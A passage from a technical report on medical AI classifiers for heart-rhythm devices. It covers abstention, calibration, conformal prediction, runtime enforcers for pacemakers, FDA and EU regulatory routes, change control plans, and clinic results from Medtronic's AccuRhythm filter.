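When the classifier declines to answer for half of the episodes, its error rate on the rest falls by more than two thirds on device A but by less than a third on device B. The remaining answers on device B are wrong four times as often as the 95% confidence implies.

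A change in the patients can make a classifier's confidence as misleading as a new device can. Suppose a network is calibrated on episodes of which half are genuine, so that a confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an episode is genuine. In a clinic where one episode in 20 is genuine, the odds before looking at the signal are 1 to 19. If the signals within each class look the same as before, an output of 95% now means odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

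Recalibration can correct such errors without retraining the network. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts the raw score z into

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))),

and fits a and b to labelled cases. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reports a network that predicted a weak heart in 28.4% of patients at outside sites, on average, when only 8.7% had one. After Platt scaling the average prediction was 8.6%. The AUC stayed at 87.8%, and the same patients stayed above the operating threshold.

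The researchers in that study fitted the correction on their own site's data, and it still worked elsewhere. They attribute the error to training that overrepresented patients with weak hearts, so the error was probably similar at every site. An error caused by a new device would not appear in the original site's data, and correcting it would take labelled recordings from that device.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

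An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a recording differs from the training data, whatever the classifier's confidence. In *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025), Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues compared six kinds small enough for a wearable. The best overall, Deep SVDD, trains a network f to map familiar recordings close to a fixed point c. The score of a new recording x is

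‖f(x) − c‖²,

its squared distance from that point, and the device refuses recordings above a chosen distance.

The researchers withheld one type of heart disease at a time from training and tested whether the detector flagged it. The detector's AUC was 99.2% for noise too strong for ECG analysis, but 67.8% to 79.8% for the withheld diseases, including 69.2% for heart attacks. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that refuses 10% of familiar recordings would refuse about 98% of that noise but only 28% of the heart attacks. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the patient has no unfamiliar disease.

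A new device can cause the opposite failure, in which the detector rejects recordings that the classifier would have read correctly. If the device's filter changes the shape of every beat, the detector may reject nearly every recording. No check on the signal alone can detect a change in what the signal means. For example, when a monitor comes loose, a flat line no longer means that the heart paused.

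An alternative is to run several versions of the classifier and refuse when they disagree. A deep ensemble trains separate networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. A common measure of disagreement is

h(average p) − average h(p), where h(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

In a two-class problem, if two networks give one class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is about 0.37 nats. If both give 0.5, it is zero, because the outputs match even though both are uncertain. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

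Repeated runs cost energy. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, compare the two approaches with

filter first: F + (1 − r) × C
repeated classification: K × C,

where F is the energy for the filter, C the energy for one run of the classifier, r the share refused and K the number of runs. With a small classifier on a microcontroller, the filter-first system used an estimated 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.8 to 17.5 for ensembles and 52.5 for dropout.

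The filter raised the share of recordings handled correctly by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over a classifier that never refuses. Correct handling meant classifying suitable recordings correctly and refusing those that were noisy or showed an unfamiliar disease. The researchers chose each method's operating point after seeing the test results, so the gain may be smaller in practice. In the 2025 study, the share handled correctly rose as the filter became stricter, then fell once it was refusing mostly suitable recordings.

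### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of plausible classes, and promises that the list will contain the correct class in a chosen share γ of cases. This share is called the coverage. The usual version, split-conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Set aside C labelled cases that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its correct class.
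3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (C + 1) × γ, rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.
5. Answer if the list contains exactly one class, and otherwise abstain.

(Sološenko and colleagues print 1 − γ instead of γ in the third step, but their results fit the version given here.)

Suppose nine calibration episodes have scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.55 and 0.85. For 80% coverage, q is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.55, so a class needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.55, or 45%, to be listed. For an episode with a 93% probability of atrial fibrillation, the system lists only that class. For one with a 52% probability, it lists both classes, because the other has 48%, and abstains. At 70% coverage, q would be 0.31 and a class would need 69%. The second episode's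 list would then be empty, and the system would again abstain.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. On a noisier device, the network tends to give the correct class a lower probability, so high scores become more common and the chance that the list contains the correct class falls below 80%.

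Studies outside cardiology show how far coverage can fall. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models on patients from another source, where coverage was 22 to 25% instead of the intended 90%. Some models still named a single class for nearly every patient, and most of those answers were wrong. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) found that coverage also fell on brain-wave recordings from new patients. Giving more weight to similar calibration cases improved coverage by up to 20%.

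Coverage is also an average across all episodes. If 10% of episodes are atrial fibrillation, a system could include the correct class for 95% of the other episodes and 45% of the fibrillation episodes, and still reach 90% overall. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that, for this reason, the coverage guarantee can fail when the proportions of the classes change.

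Setting a separate q for each class protects the rarer class but can make the answers useless. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage was close to 90%, but 72.7% of the lists contained both possible outcomes. A report on a conformal system should therefore give the share of cases answered and the error rate among them as well as coverage.

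Sološenko and colleagues tested the method on their two smartwatch detectors. They calibrated both on clean simulated pulse signals and then added artefacts, so the new signals were not exchangeable with the calibration signals. When the watch shifted on the wrist for 12 seconds, the neural network missed about 6,000 of 10,000 signals with atrial fibrillation. At 90% coverage, it abstained on only 6% of all 20,000 signals, or about 1,200. Even if all the abstentions had been on missed signals, the network would still have classified about 4,800 signals with atrial fibrillation as "no fibrillation".

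The detector that works from rhythm measurements abstained on 34% of the same signals. Across all artefacts, abstention removed 36 to 64% of that detector's false alarms but only 6 to 12% of the network's. A manufacturer that monitored only the abstention rate would hardly have noticed the network's failure. Measuring coverage would have revealed it, but that requires signals with correct labels.

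### Who gets refused

Many smartwatches already leave some ECGs unclassified. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* lists "poor recording" and "inconclusive recording" among the results that three models can display. A meta-analysis, *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, estimates that 15% of smartwatch ECGs are inconclusive (95% confidence interval 11 to 20%).

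Some recordings go unclassified because the heart rate is above a fixed limit. According to the meta-analysis, this limit is 150 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 120 for Samsung's watch and 100 for the Withings ScanWatch. Untreated atrial fibrillation often causes a fast heart rate, so these limits exclude many of the people the watches are meant to identify.

*Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* reports that the algorithm labelled recordings from 13% of patients with atrial fibrillation as noise, compared with less than 1% of those in normal rhythm. Inconclusive results were also more common in people over 65. Sensitivity was 96.3% when inconclusive recordings were excluded and 77% when they were included. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* reports that, in a test of 734 patients, the Apple Watch had a sensitivity of 88% among the recordings it classified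 and 69% among all recordings. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests the watch classified about 78% of recordings with atrial fibrillation. The same calculation for specificity suggests it classified about 83% of recordings without atrial fibrillation, a much smaller gap than with the analog watch.

An inconclusive recording can still contain enough information for a diagnosis. In a study of the KardiaBand, a watch strap with electrodes, the algorithm could not classify 57 of 169 recordings. Specialists who read those recordings reached 100% sensitivity and 80% specificity, according to *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning*. In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, a new algorithm left 10 of 824 recordings inconclusive, compared with 133 for the manufacturers' algorithms. Fewer inconclusive results help only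 if the extra answers are correct, so a buyer should ask for the new algorithm's error rate on the recordings that the older algorithms left inconclusive.

### After a refusal

A server filter can send an episode to the clinic when its classifier declines to answer, and Medtronic's AccuRhythm has rules that let some episodes bypass its neural network. The patient loses little, because staff read the episode as they would have without the filter. This takes staff time, mostly at clinics whose patients have unusual signals.

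When a reading is uncertain, a watch can ask for another recording. For background readings, Sološenko and colleagues propose that it stay silent instead, which avoids needless worry. But a wearer whose signal is always uncertain can't distinguish that silence from a normal result. After repeated uncertain readings, the watch should tell the wearer that it cannot check their rhythm.

An ICD has seconds and nobody to ask, so the maker has to choose a default action in advance. Let p be the probability that a refused rhythm is dangerous, M the harm of leaving a dangerous rhythm untreated and S the harm of an unnecessary shock. Treating causes less expected harm than withholding treatment if

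p × M > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + M).

If an untreated arrhythmia is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary shock, this limit is 1/51, or about 2%. Defaulting to therapy is then right for most rhythms that have already met an ICD's criteria for rate and duration. It would be dangerous for a network that judges every ten-second window, because declining to classify one harmless window in 10,000 would cause about 316 unnecessary shocks a year.

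Waiting gives the rhythm or the noise time to stop. MADIT-RIT favours longer delays, but the trial used its longest delay only below 200 beats per minute. It also delayed therapy for every rhythm in a rate zone, including the clear ones, so it does not show how long an ICD can safely wait when its classifier is uncertain. A reasonable default would be for the device to wait at lower rates, treating once a time limit passes, and to treat promptly at rates typical of ventricular fibrillation.

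What the device does next should also depend on why the classifier declined. If the cause is a broken lead, waiting may not help because the noise returns, and defaulting to therapy can cause repeated shocks. The device should then check the far-field electrogram and withhold the shock if it shows normal beats.

One way to provide a safe default is to have the conventional rules determine when to treat and allow the network only to block a shock. If the network abstains, the device follows the rules. The network can't add unnecessary shocks, but it can still cause a death by blocking a necessary one with high confidence. The team therefore has to measure how often the network blocks shocks for true arrhythmias, especially under noise, when its confidence can stay high as its sensitivity falls.

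### Monitors that enforce a rule

A runtime monitor checks a program's behaviour while it runs. Some monitors can also correct it. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, built one and tried it on pacemaker software. Their enforcer sits between the program and the heart, and repeats these steps:

1. Read the incoming signals. If they would break the rule whatever the program did, replace them with permitted ones.
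2. Run the program on the result.
3. Read the program's output, and replace it if it would break the rule.
4. Release the output at once.

The enforcer can't delay or block an output, because a pacemaker has to act on time. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that the enforcer's output always satisfies the rule and that it changes nothing when no change is needed. They also proved the condition for such an enforcer to exist, which is that every permitted state must have at least one next step that satisfies the rule. For example, a rule that forbids pacing for 400 milliseconds after a beat but requires a pulse within 300 would fail this condition, because after 300 milliseconds without another beat, the device would break the rule whether it paced or waited.

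In the pacemaker example, the rule was that atrial and ventricular signals must not arrive at the same time, and the device must not pace both chambers at once. The researchers connected the software to a simulated heart that produced faulty pulses. The enforcer increased the average computing time by 12%, from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds per step.

The proof treats the program as a black box, so it would also hold if the program contained a neural network. But it covers only the rule as written. When several replacements are permitted, the basic version of the enforcer picks one at random, and that choice may not be medically sensible. If atrial and ventricular signals arrive together, the enforcer could discard the real ventricular beat, and the pacemaker might then deliver an unnecessary pulse.

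The enforcer also depends on the same sensing as the pacemaker. Suppose a verified fallback guarantees a pulse whenever one second passes without a detected beat. If the device counts muscle noise as beats, the one-second timer keeps resetting, and the fallback withholds pacing from a patient whose heart has stopped, even though it is following its rule. Many pacemakers therefore switch to fixed-rate pacing when they sense continuous noise. For shocks, a monitor can enforce limits on timing or on the number of shocks in a row, but it can't enforce "never shock a normal rhythm" because it would first have to recognize a normal rhythm, which is the classifier's task.

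## What regulators and standards ask for

How much testing a maker has to show a regulator depends on where it sells the device and how much harm an error could do. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Pacemakers, ICDs, AEDs and wearable defibrillators are in class III, the highest, and normally need premarket approval. Implanted heart monitors, ECG patches and most software that classifies heart signals are in class II and usually reach the market through a lighter procedure called 510(k). FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

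### Approval and clearance

To get premarket approval, the maker must give FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. For a new type of ICD, the evidence generally includes a clinical trial. FDA also reviews how the maker builds the device, and publishes a summary of the evidence. The error counts for the Jewel's shock classifier come from such a summary.

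In a 510(k) submission, the maker compares its device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market that must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. For a filter that sorts stored episodes, a test on old, labelled recordings may be enough.

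The new device can then serve as a predicate itself. Monebo, which sells ECG analysis software to device makers, says that 51 later clearances trace back to its earlier products (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library*). Small losses in performance can add up over a long chain of predicates, even if every comparison is fair. If each device could be half a percentage point less sensitive than its predicate, then after ten such steps a device could be five points less sensitive than the original.

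When no suitable predicate exists, the maker can request De Novo classification. FDA judges the device on the evidence for that device and, if it grants the request, creates a new device type with "special controls", which are requirements for every device of that type. Later makers of devices of that type can use 510(k).

The same neural network could therefore need premarket approval inside an ICD but only clearance on a server. Once a device is approved, its maker can change it through supplements, without a clinical trial for every version. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) reports a median of 50 supplements per original approval. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead went on sale through one of these supplements without a prior clinical trial. Medtronic withdrew it in 2007 because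 it fractured too often.

### Special controls for watches

Most rhythm software on watches falls under two device types that FDA created in 2018, when it authorized Apple's ECG app and irregular-rhythm notification. Citeline's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App* reports that FDA wrote the ECG controls into its regulations more than three years later.

| | ECG software (21 CFR 870.2345) | PPG software (21 CFR 870.2790) |
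|---|---|---|
| Clinical test, under expected conditions of use | Users can obtain a good enough ECG; sensitivity, with either specificity or positive predictive value | Performance of the detection algorithm |
| Other performance test | Detection on recordings that experts have already adjudicated | Ability to recognize an adequate signal |
| Test with users | They can use it from the labelling alone, understand the result and know when to seek care | The same |
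| Labelling | Situations in which it may perform worse than expected; summary of the clinical test | The same |

The two sets of controls address noise through the expected conditions of use and the signal-quality requirements. Neither specifies a minimum sensitivity, a noise level or a number of skin tones to test. A maker of ECG software can also report positive predictive value instead of specificity, and positive predictive value is higher when many of the volunteers have atrial fibrillation.

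Some notifications may not be subject to these controls. FDA does not examine low-risk "general wellness" products as medical devices, and it revised its policy on them in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, a wellness product may now suggest that the wearer see a health professional, as long as it does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give clinical thresholds. A message about possible atrial fibrillation does not qualify because it names a disease, but a vaguer message based on the same pulse signal might. FDA expects makers to validate the values that such products display, but has not made clear how.

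Some software that helps professionals make clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation, but Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises makers to expect FDA oversight if the software interprets signals.

### The September 2026 order

Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that an FDA order placing "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" in class II took effect on 11 September 2026. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists the Federal Register notice under 10 September. The order formalizes an August 2023 decision on Viz HCM, which searches 12-lead ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

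The new type excludes software that detects arrhythmias. A maker of a rhythm classifier therefore can't use it, but its controls are worth reading because they deal with changed conditions in much more detail than the watch controls do. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* sets these requirements, among others:

- The test data must come from actual patients and cover the sources and signal quality likely in use.
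- They must include enough cases from each important subgroup, including groups defined by recording hardware, to calculate a confidence interval for each.
- They must come from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data.
- The maker must describe how the recording hardware affects performance and how the software checks signal quality.
- The labelling must name the tested hardware, the minimum expected performance and the groups in which the software may do worse.

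FDA's review of Viz HCM shows how loosely such rules can be applied. The test used 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

| Hospital | AUC | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWH | 98.2% | 73.9% (65.0–81.2) | 98.9% |
| MGH | 98.6% | 70.1% (60.8–78.0) | 99.6% |
| SH | 94.8% | 57.5% (46.1–68.2) | 99.0% |

Two of the hospitals are in the Boston area and the third is in nearby Salem, so sites can evidently count as "geographically diverse" without being far apart. Sensitivity was still 16 percentage points lower in Salem than at the first hospital, although the AUC differed by only three points. A sensitivity gap of that size would arise by chance in about one in 50 comparisons of two such groups, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three hospitals to compare.

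The test provides little evidence of how the software handles noise, because the annotators excluded ECGs with a corrupt lead. The FDA mentions an analysis by make and model of ECG machine but doesn't report the results. The software missed 92 of 291 cases of the disease. The FDA argues that specificity is high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but specificity only measures how often the software is right about people without the disease.

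The summary handles prevalence well. In the test set, 199 of 224 alarms (89%) were true. FDA instead reports a positive predictive value of 13.7%, calculated for a population in which two people in 1,000 have the disease.

### Guidance on the life cycle of AI devices

FDA also publishes nonbinding guidance on what its reviewers expect from device makers. In January 2025 it issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers AI devices from design to maintenance and lists the documents a submission should contain. MedTech Dive reports that developers have to train their models on data that reflect the intended population.

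FDA had still not finalized the draft in October 2026. It had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. The final version is among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so it could appear by September 2027. Mondaq's *Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that in January FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. That guidance had separated three questions: whether the output relates to a real clinical condition, whether the software computes it correctly, and whether it works in the intended patients.

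### One update under a change control plan

A maker that retrains a classifier ordinarily needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the possible harms. FDA reviews it together with the device, through either route. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance to December 2024, and RAPS (2024) notes that the guidance added a section on version control. The National Law Review describes a later final version from August 2025.

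The best-documented plans are for imaging software. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) makes a plan part of the definition of one device type. In cardiology, the FDA authorized a plan for software that measures the heart on MRI scans, according to the company's statement in *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026).

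For heart signals, consider an invented filter that checks atrial fibrillation episodes from an implanted monitor. Its sensitivity is 99%, and it removes 80% of false episodes. The maker wants to retrain it every year on newly labelled episodes. Its plan could draw the line like this:

| Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|
| New weights for the same network, trained on episodes from the same monitor models | A new arrhythmia |
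| An operating threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 | Use in children |
| | Confirming atrial fibrillation without staff review |

The maker could also include a new monitor model, but would have to specify in advance how to collect and test recordings from it.

**Tests to repeat.** Retraining can change any of the network's answers, so the maker has to repeat the whole performance test, including the results for each monitor model, for early beats and for added noise. The test patients must not appear in the new training data. Suppose the plan allows a loss of sensitivity of at most one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The maker runs both versions on one true episode from each of 1,500 patients. The new version discards 9 episodes that the old one kept, and keeps 6 that the old one discarded. The net loss is 3 in 1,500, or 0.2 points. With b = 9, c = 6 and n = 1,500, the upper limit is approximately

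(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.2% + 0.42% = 0.62%.

The version passes. The maker should always compare a new version with the one that FDA originally reviewed. If it compared each version only with the one before, sensitivity could fall by as much as one percentage point a year and every update would still pass. The maker also needs new test patients from time to time, so that yearly updates don't gradually tune the network to the old ones.

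The plan might require the maker to restore the old version of the filter if experts review 1,000 randomly chosen discards a month and find nine or more true episodes. In clinics where a fifth of the episodes are true, the filter discards 2 true and 640 false episodes out of every 1,000, so about 0.3% of its discards are true and the experts should find about three a month. With an unchanged filter, they would find nine or more by chance in about one month in 200. If sensitivity had fallen to 97%, they would find about nine a month on average, and there would be an 83% chance of detecting the problem within two months.

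Restoring the old version protects only future patients. The maker also has to run the old version on every episode the new one discarded, and send the clinics any it would have kept. This is possible only if the server stores discarded episodes and records which version handled each one.

### Standards for ambulatory ECG

Two overlapping standards describe how to test software that analyses long ECG recordings. IEC 60601-2-47 covers the safety and performance of ambulatory ECG systems, meaning recorders that people wear during daily life. ANSI/AAMI EC57, from the US, covers the testing of rhythm algorithms. (AEDs have their own standard, and separate immunity standards cover electromagnetic interference.)

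The core of EC57 is a beat-by-beat comparison:

1. Run the software on public databases of labelled ECGs. These include the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database and the noise stress test recordings.
2. Ignore the first five minutes of each recording, which the software may use to learn the patient's normal beats.
3. Match each detected beat to a labelled one if the two are no more than 150 milliseconds apart. An unmatched label is a missed beat, and an unmatched detection is a false one.
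4. Report sensitivity and positive predictive value for all beats, and separately for early beats from the ventricles and from above them. Score atrial fibrillation and ventricular fibrillation by episode and by duration.
5. List the results for each recording, then combine them with every beat weighted equally ("gross") and with every recording weighted equally ("average").

Gross and average results can differ greatly. Suppose the software finds every early ventricular beat in nine recordings with 100 each, but only half of the 2,000 in a tenth. Gross sensitivity is 1,900 out of 2,900, or 66%, while average sensitivity is 95%. If a manufacturer reports only the average, readers can't see that the software missed half of one patient's abnormal beats.

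The EC57 standard makes results comparable but sets no passing score, and its databases are poorly suited to testing neural networks. The databases are public and decades old, so a network may have been trained on the test recordings. The beat comparison excludes the MIT-BIH recordings with paced beats, which are common in people with implants, and none of the recordings come from a watch's light sensor or an electrode inside the heart. A good EC57 result is a reasonable minimum for a patch or a monitor, but it can't replace testing on the device's own signals.

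### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also sorts devices by risk, but draws the lines in different places.

| Device | US route | EU class |
|---|---|---|
| ICD, pacemaker, AED | Premarket approval | III |
| Implanted heart monitor | 510(k) | III |
| Watch software for atrial fibrillation | 510(k), under special controls | Usually IIa |
| Software that classifies transmitted episodes | 510(k) | IIa to III, depending on the harm an error could do and whether the software counts as an accessory to the implant |

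The largest difference concerns implanted heart monitors. The EU puts all powered implants and their accessories in class III, even if they give no therapy. Other software that informs decisions is class IIa by default, IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body, which is a private company designated by the authorities, checks the maker's documents and quality system. The maker must write a clinical evaluation, which may rely on published data and on equivalent devices. For implants and class III devices, it must normally also run a clinical investigation. It must keep collecting clinical data after launch. The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, but does not list any noise tests.

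The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical AI that must be assessed by a notified body, and so nearly every classifier discussed here. The maker must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people and setting in which the system will work. It must also state the system's accuracy, make the system resilient to errors and faults, keep logs, and enable a person to oversee it. Oversight is easy to arrange for a filter that runs on a server, but an ICD has to act within seconds, so oversight can only mean programming the device beforehand and reviewing its decisions afterwards.

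The Act has a counterpart to the US change control plan. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need a third-party check, such as medical devices. The rules for medical devices may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly and the requirements would come through device law instead. A maker should check whether that proposal was adopted before preparing for the 2028 date.

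### What summaries, recalls and reports reveal

Published records give some idea of what device makers show in practice. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices. The study design was missing from 46.7% of the summaries, and the size of the training set from 53.3%. Without the study design, a reader can't tell whether the test patients came from other hospitals or whether anyone removed noisy recordings. The missing details may still be in the confidential files that FDA reviewed, so these figures don't measure how much testing the makers did.

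Recalls reveal problems that emerge after a device reaches the market. A recall can be a correction as well as a removal, so a maker that updates faulty software on its server may be carrying out a recall even though the device stays in use. In the EU, the maker sends users a field safety notice, which describes the fault and what to do about it. For a classifier, a useful notice would list the affected software versions and dates so that clinics could find the episodes to read again.

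Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls of 60 AI devices, with 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorization. They link these early recalls to missing clinical validation. The link is plausible, but the share of early recalls is somewhat inflated because FDA authorized many of the devices only recently, leaving less time for later recalls. Only 60 of the roughly 950 devices in the study were recalled, and most of the 950 analyse images.

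Reuters found at least 1,401 incident reports to the FDA, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the agency's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, February 2026). Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Some concerned Medtronic's heart monitors.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but reporting is voluntary for most doctors and patients. One event can produce several reports, a report does not establish the cause, and the database does not record how many people use each device. For a server filter, the counts are probably far too low, because clinics never see the episodes it discards and so can't report them.

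### The argument over the lighter route

The case for 510(k) is strongest where a person still checks the result and one missed episode rarely prevents a diagnosis. Tests on old recordings can also be far larger than a trial. The DeepRhythmAI study covered nearly 100 times as many patients as Abbott's prospective study of its filters. For a rare event such as a pause, the size of the test matters more than a prospective design. Requiring a trial for every new version would also delay fixes for known faults.

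Critics can argue that showing a device is as good as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, gives weak assurance if nobody measured the predicate under noise or on other devices. Old recordings can't show how staff will behave once they trust the filter, or how the signal will change with the next generation of hardware. The summaries also omit too much for hospitals to make up for a thin review with their own judgement.

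Clearance based on recordings seems defensible for a filter if someone checks a sample of what it discards, but much less so for software whose negative results nobody checks. Whichever route applies, the easiest improvement would be to extend the Viz HCM controls to rhythm software and enforce them, including the requirement for results from each recording device. FDA's summary left those results out, but makers that follow the controls will already have them.

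## Comparing trial results with use in clinics

Once a classifier is in use, nobody labels every episode, so makers and clinics have to judge it mostly from the alerts that staff read. This can be misleading, for example with implanted heart monitors. Makers of these monitors have published test results for their server filters, and clinics have begun to report their results after switching them on.

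### How AccuRhythm hides episodes

AccuRhythm AI, Medtronic's server-based filter, uses convolutional networks to check each episode that a monitor has stored as atrial fibrillation or a pause. The networks classify each one as false or "true/indeterminate", and the server hides those classified as false from the clinic and shows the rest. The networks do not check other episodes, such as slow rhythms.

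*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lists four groups of episodes that bypass rules keep visible: episodes linked to symptoms, atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour, infrequent pauses, and pauses recorded under certain programmed settings. These rules protect many of the episodes that matter most, but not a 20-minute run of atrial fibrillation that the patient did not feel, or frequent pauses in someone who faints without marking the event. Medtronic's brochure *LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitoring (ICM) System* warns that the filter may classify a true episode as false and suppress it.

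### Where the validation figures come from

The reductions of 88.2% and 97.4% in false alerts apply only to the LINQ II, the newer of two monitors. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* gives separate results for the older Reveal LINQ.

| | LINQ II | Reveal LINQ |
|---|---|---|
| False atrial fibrillation alerts removed | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| False pause alerts removed | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| True atrial fibrillation alerts kept | 99% | 98.2% |
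| True pause alerts kept | 100% | 99.9% |

The filter leaves about eight times as many false pauses on the Reveal LINQ as on the LINQ II (21.6% versus 2.6%), and it wrongly removes nearly twice as much true atrial fibrillation.

Medtronic (2023) reports that a second version of the filter raised the reduction in false atrial fibrillation alerts from 74.1% to 88.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the source cited is a company white paper marked "data on file". The 16,301 patients mentioned in the announcement were probably not the test group. According to the brochure for the earlier version, Medtronic projected its validation results onto 16,301 patients to estimate how much time clinics would save.

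The test was much smaller. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,856 atrial fibrillation episodes from 955 patients and 2,766 pause episodes from 382 patients. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis* gives the same reductions but a validation set of 5,025 recordings instead of 1,856. The larger set may include other fast rhythms, but neither paper explains the difference. Both papers have Medtronic employees among their authors.

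The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) public documents do not resolve this question. The FDA first cleared the filter for the LINQ II in June 2021 (Brusco, 2024). In April 2023, it cleared the filter for the Reveal LINQ based on bench testing, with the LINQ II version as the predicate. According to the public summary, all results met the criteria in Medtronic's validation plan, but the summary includes neither the criteria nor the results.

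### What happened in Scotland

Alexander and colleagues studied 445 patients at four NHS Scotland sites. Nearly all had the Reveal LINQ (438), and nearly all had received their device because of fainting (440). The service switched AccuRhythm on for everyone, and the researchers compared the alerts staff saw in the 12 months before the switch with those in the 12 months after.

| Site | Patients | Alerts shown before | Alerts shown after | Alerts hidden after | Share hidden |
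|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 2,360 | 1,203 | 599 | 33% |
| 2 | 242 | 1,716 | 1,100 | 339 | 24% |
| 3 | 56 | 112 | 147 | 31 | 17% |
| 4 | 54 | 73 | 59 | 38 | 39% |
| All | 445 | 4,261 | 2,509 | 1,007 | 28.6% |

The table shows that the monitors sent 3,516 alerts after activation that could have reached staff, and that the filter hid 1,007 of them (28.6%). The number of alerts that staff saw fell by 41.1%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this fall as a 29% reduction, which is the share of alerts that the filter hid.

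Only the 28.6% figure measures the filter's effect. Staff saw 1,752 fewer alerts than the year before, but 745 of that drop occurred because the monitors sent fewer alerts. At site 3, staff saw more alerts after the filter was activated than before, although it hid 17% of the alerts sent there.

A shorter follow-up could explain the 745 missing alerts. The paper gives the activation date as 25 May 2025, but it was published on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. Either the date is wrong or the second period was shorter than a year. If alerts had kept arriving at the old rate, ten months would have produced about 3,550, close to the 3,516 observed. Reprogramming could also have contributed, as could lost connections, since 104 patients were disconnected from remote monitoring at times. The share of alerts hidden does not depend on the length of follow-up, because its numerator and denominator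 come from the same period.

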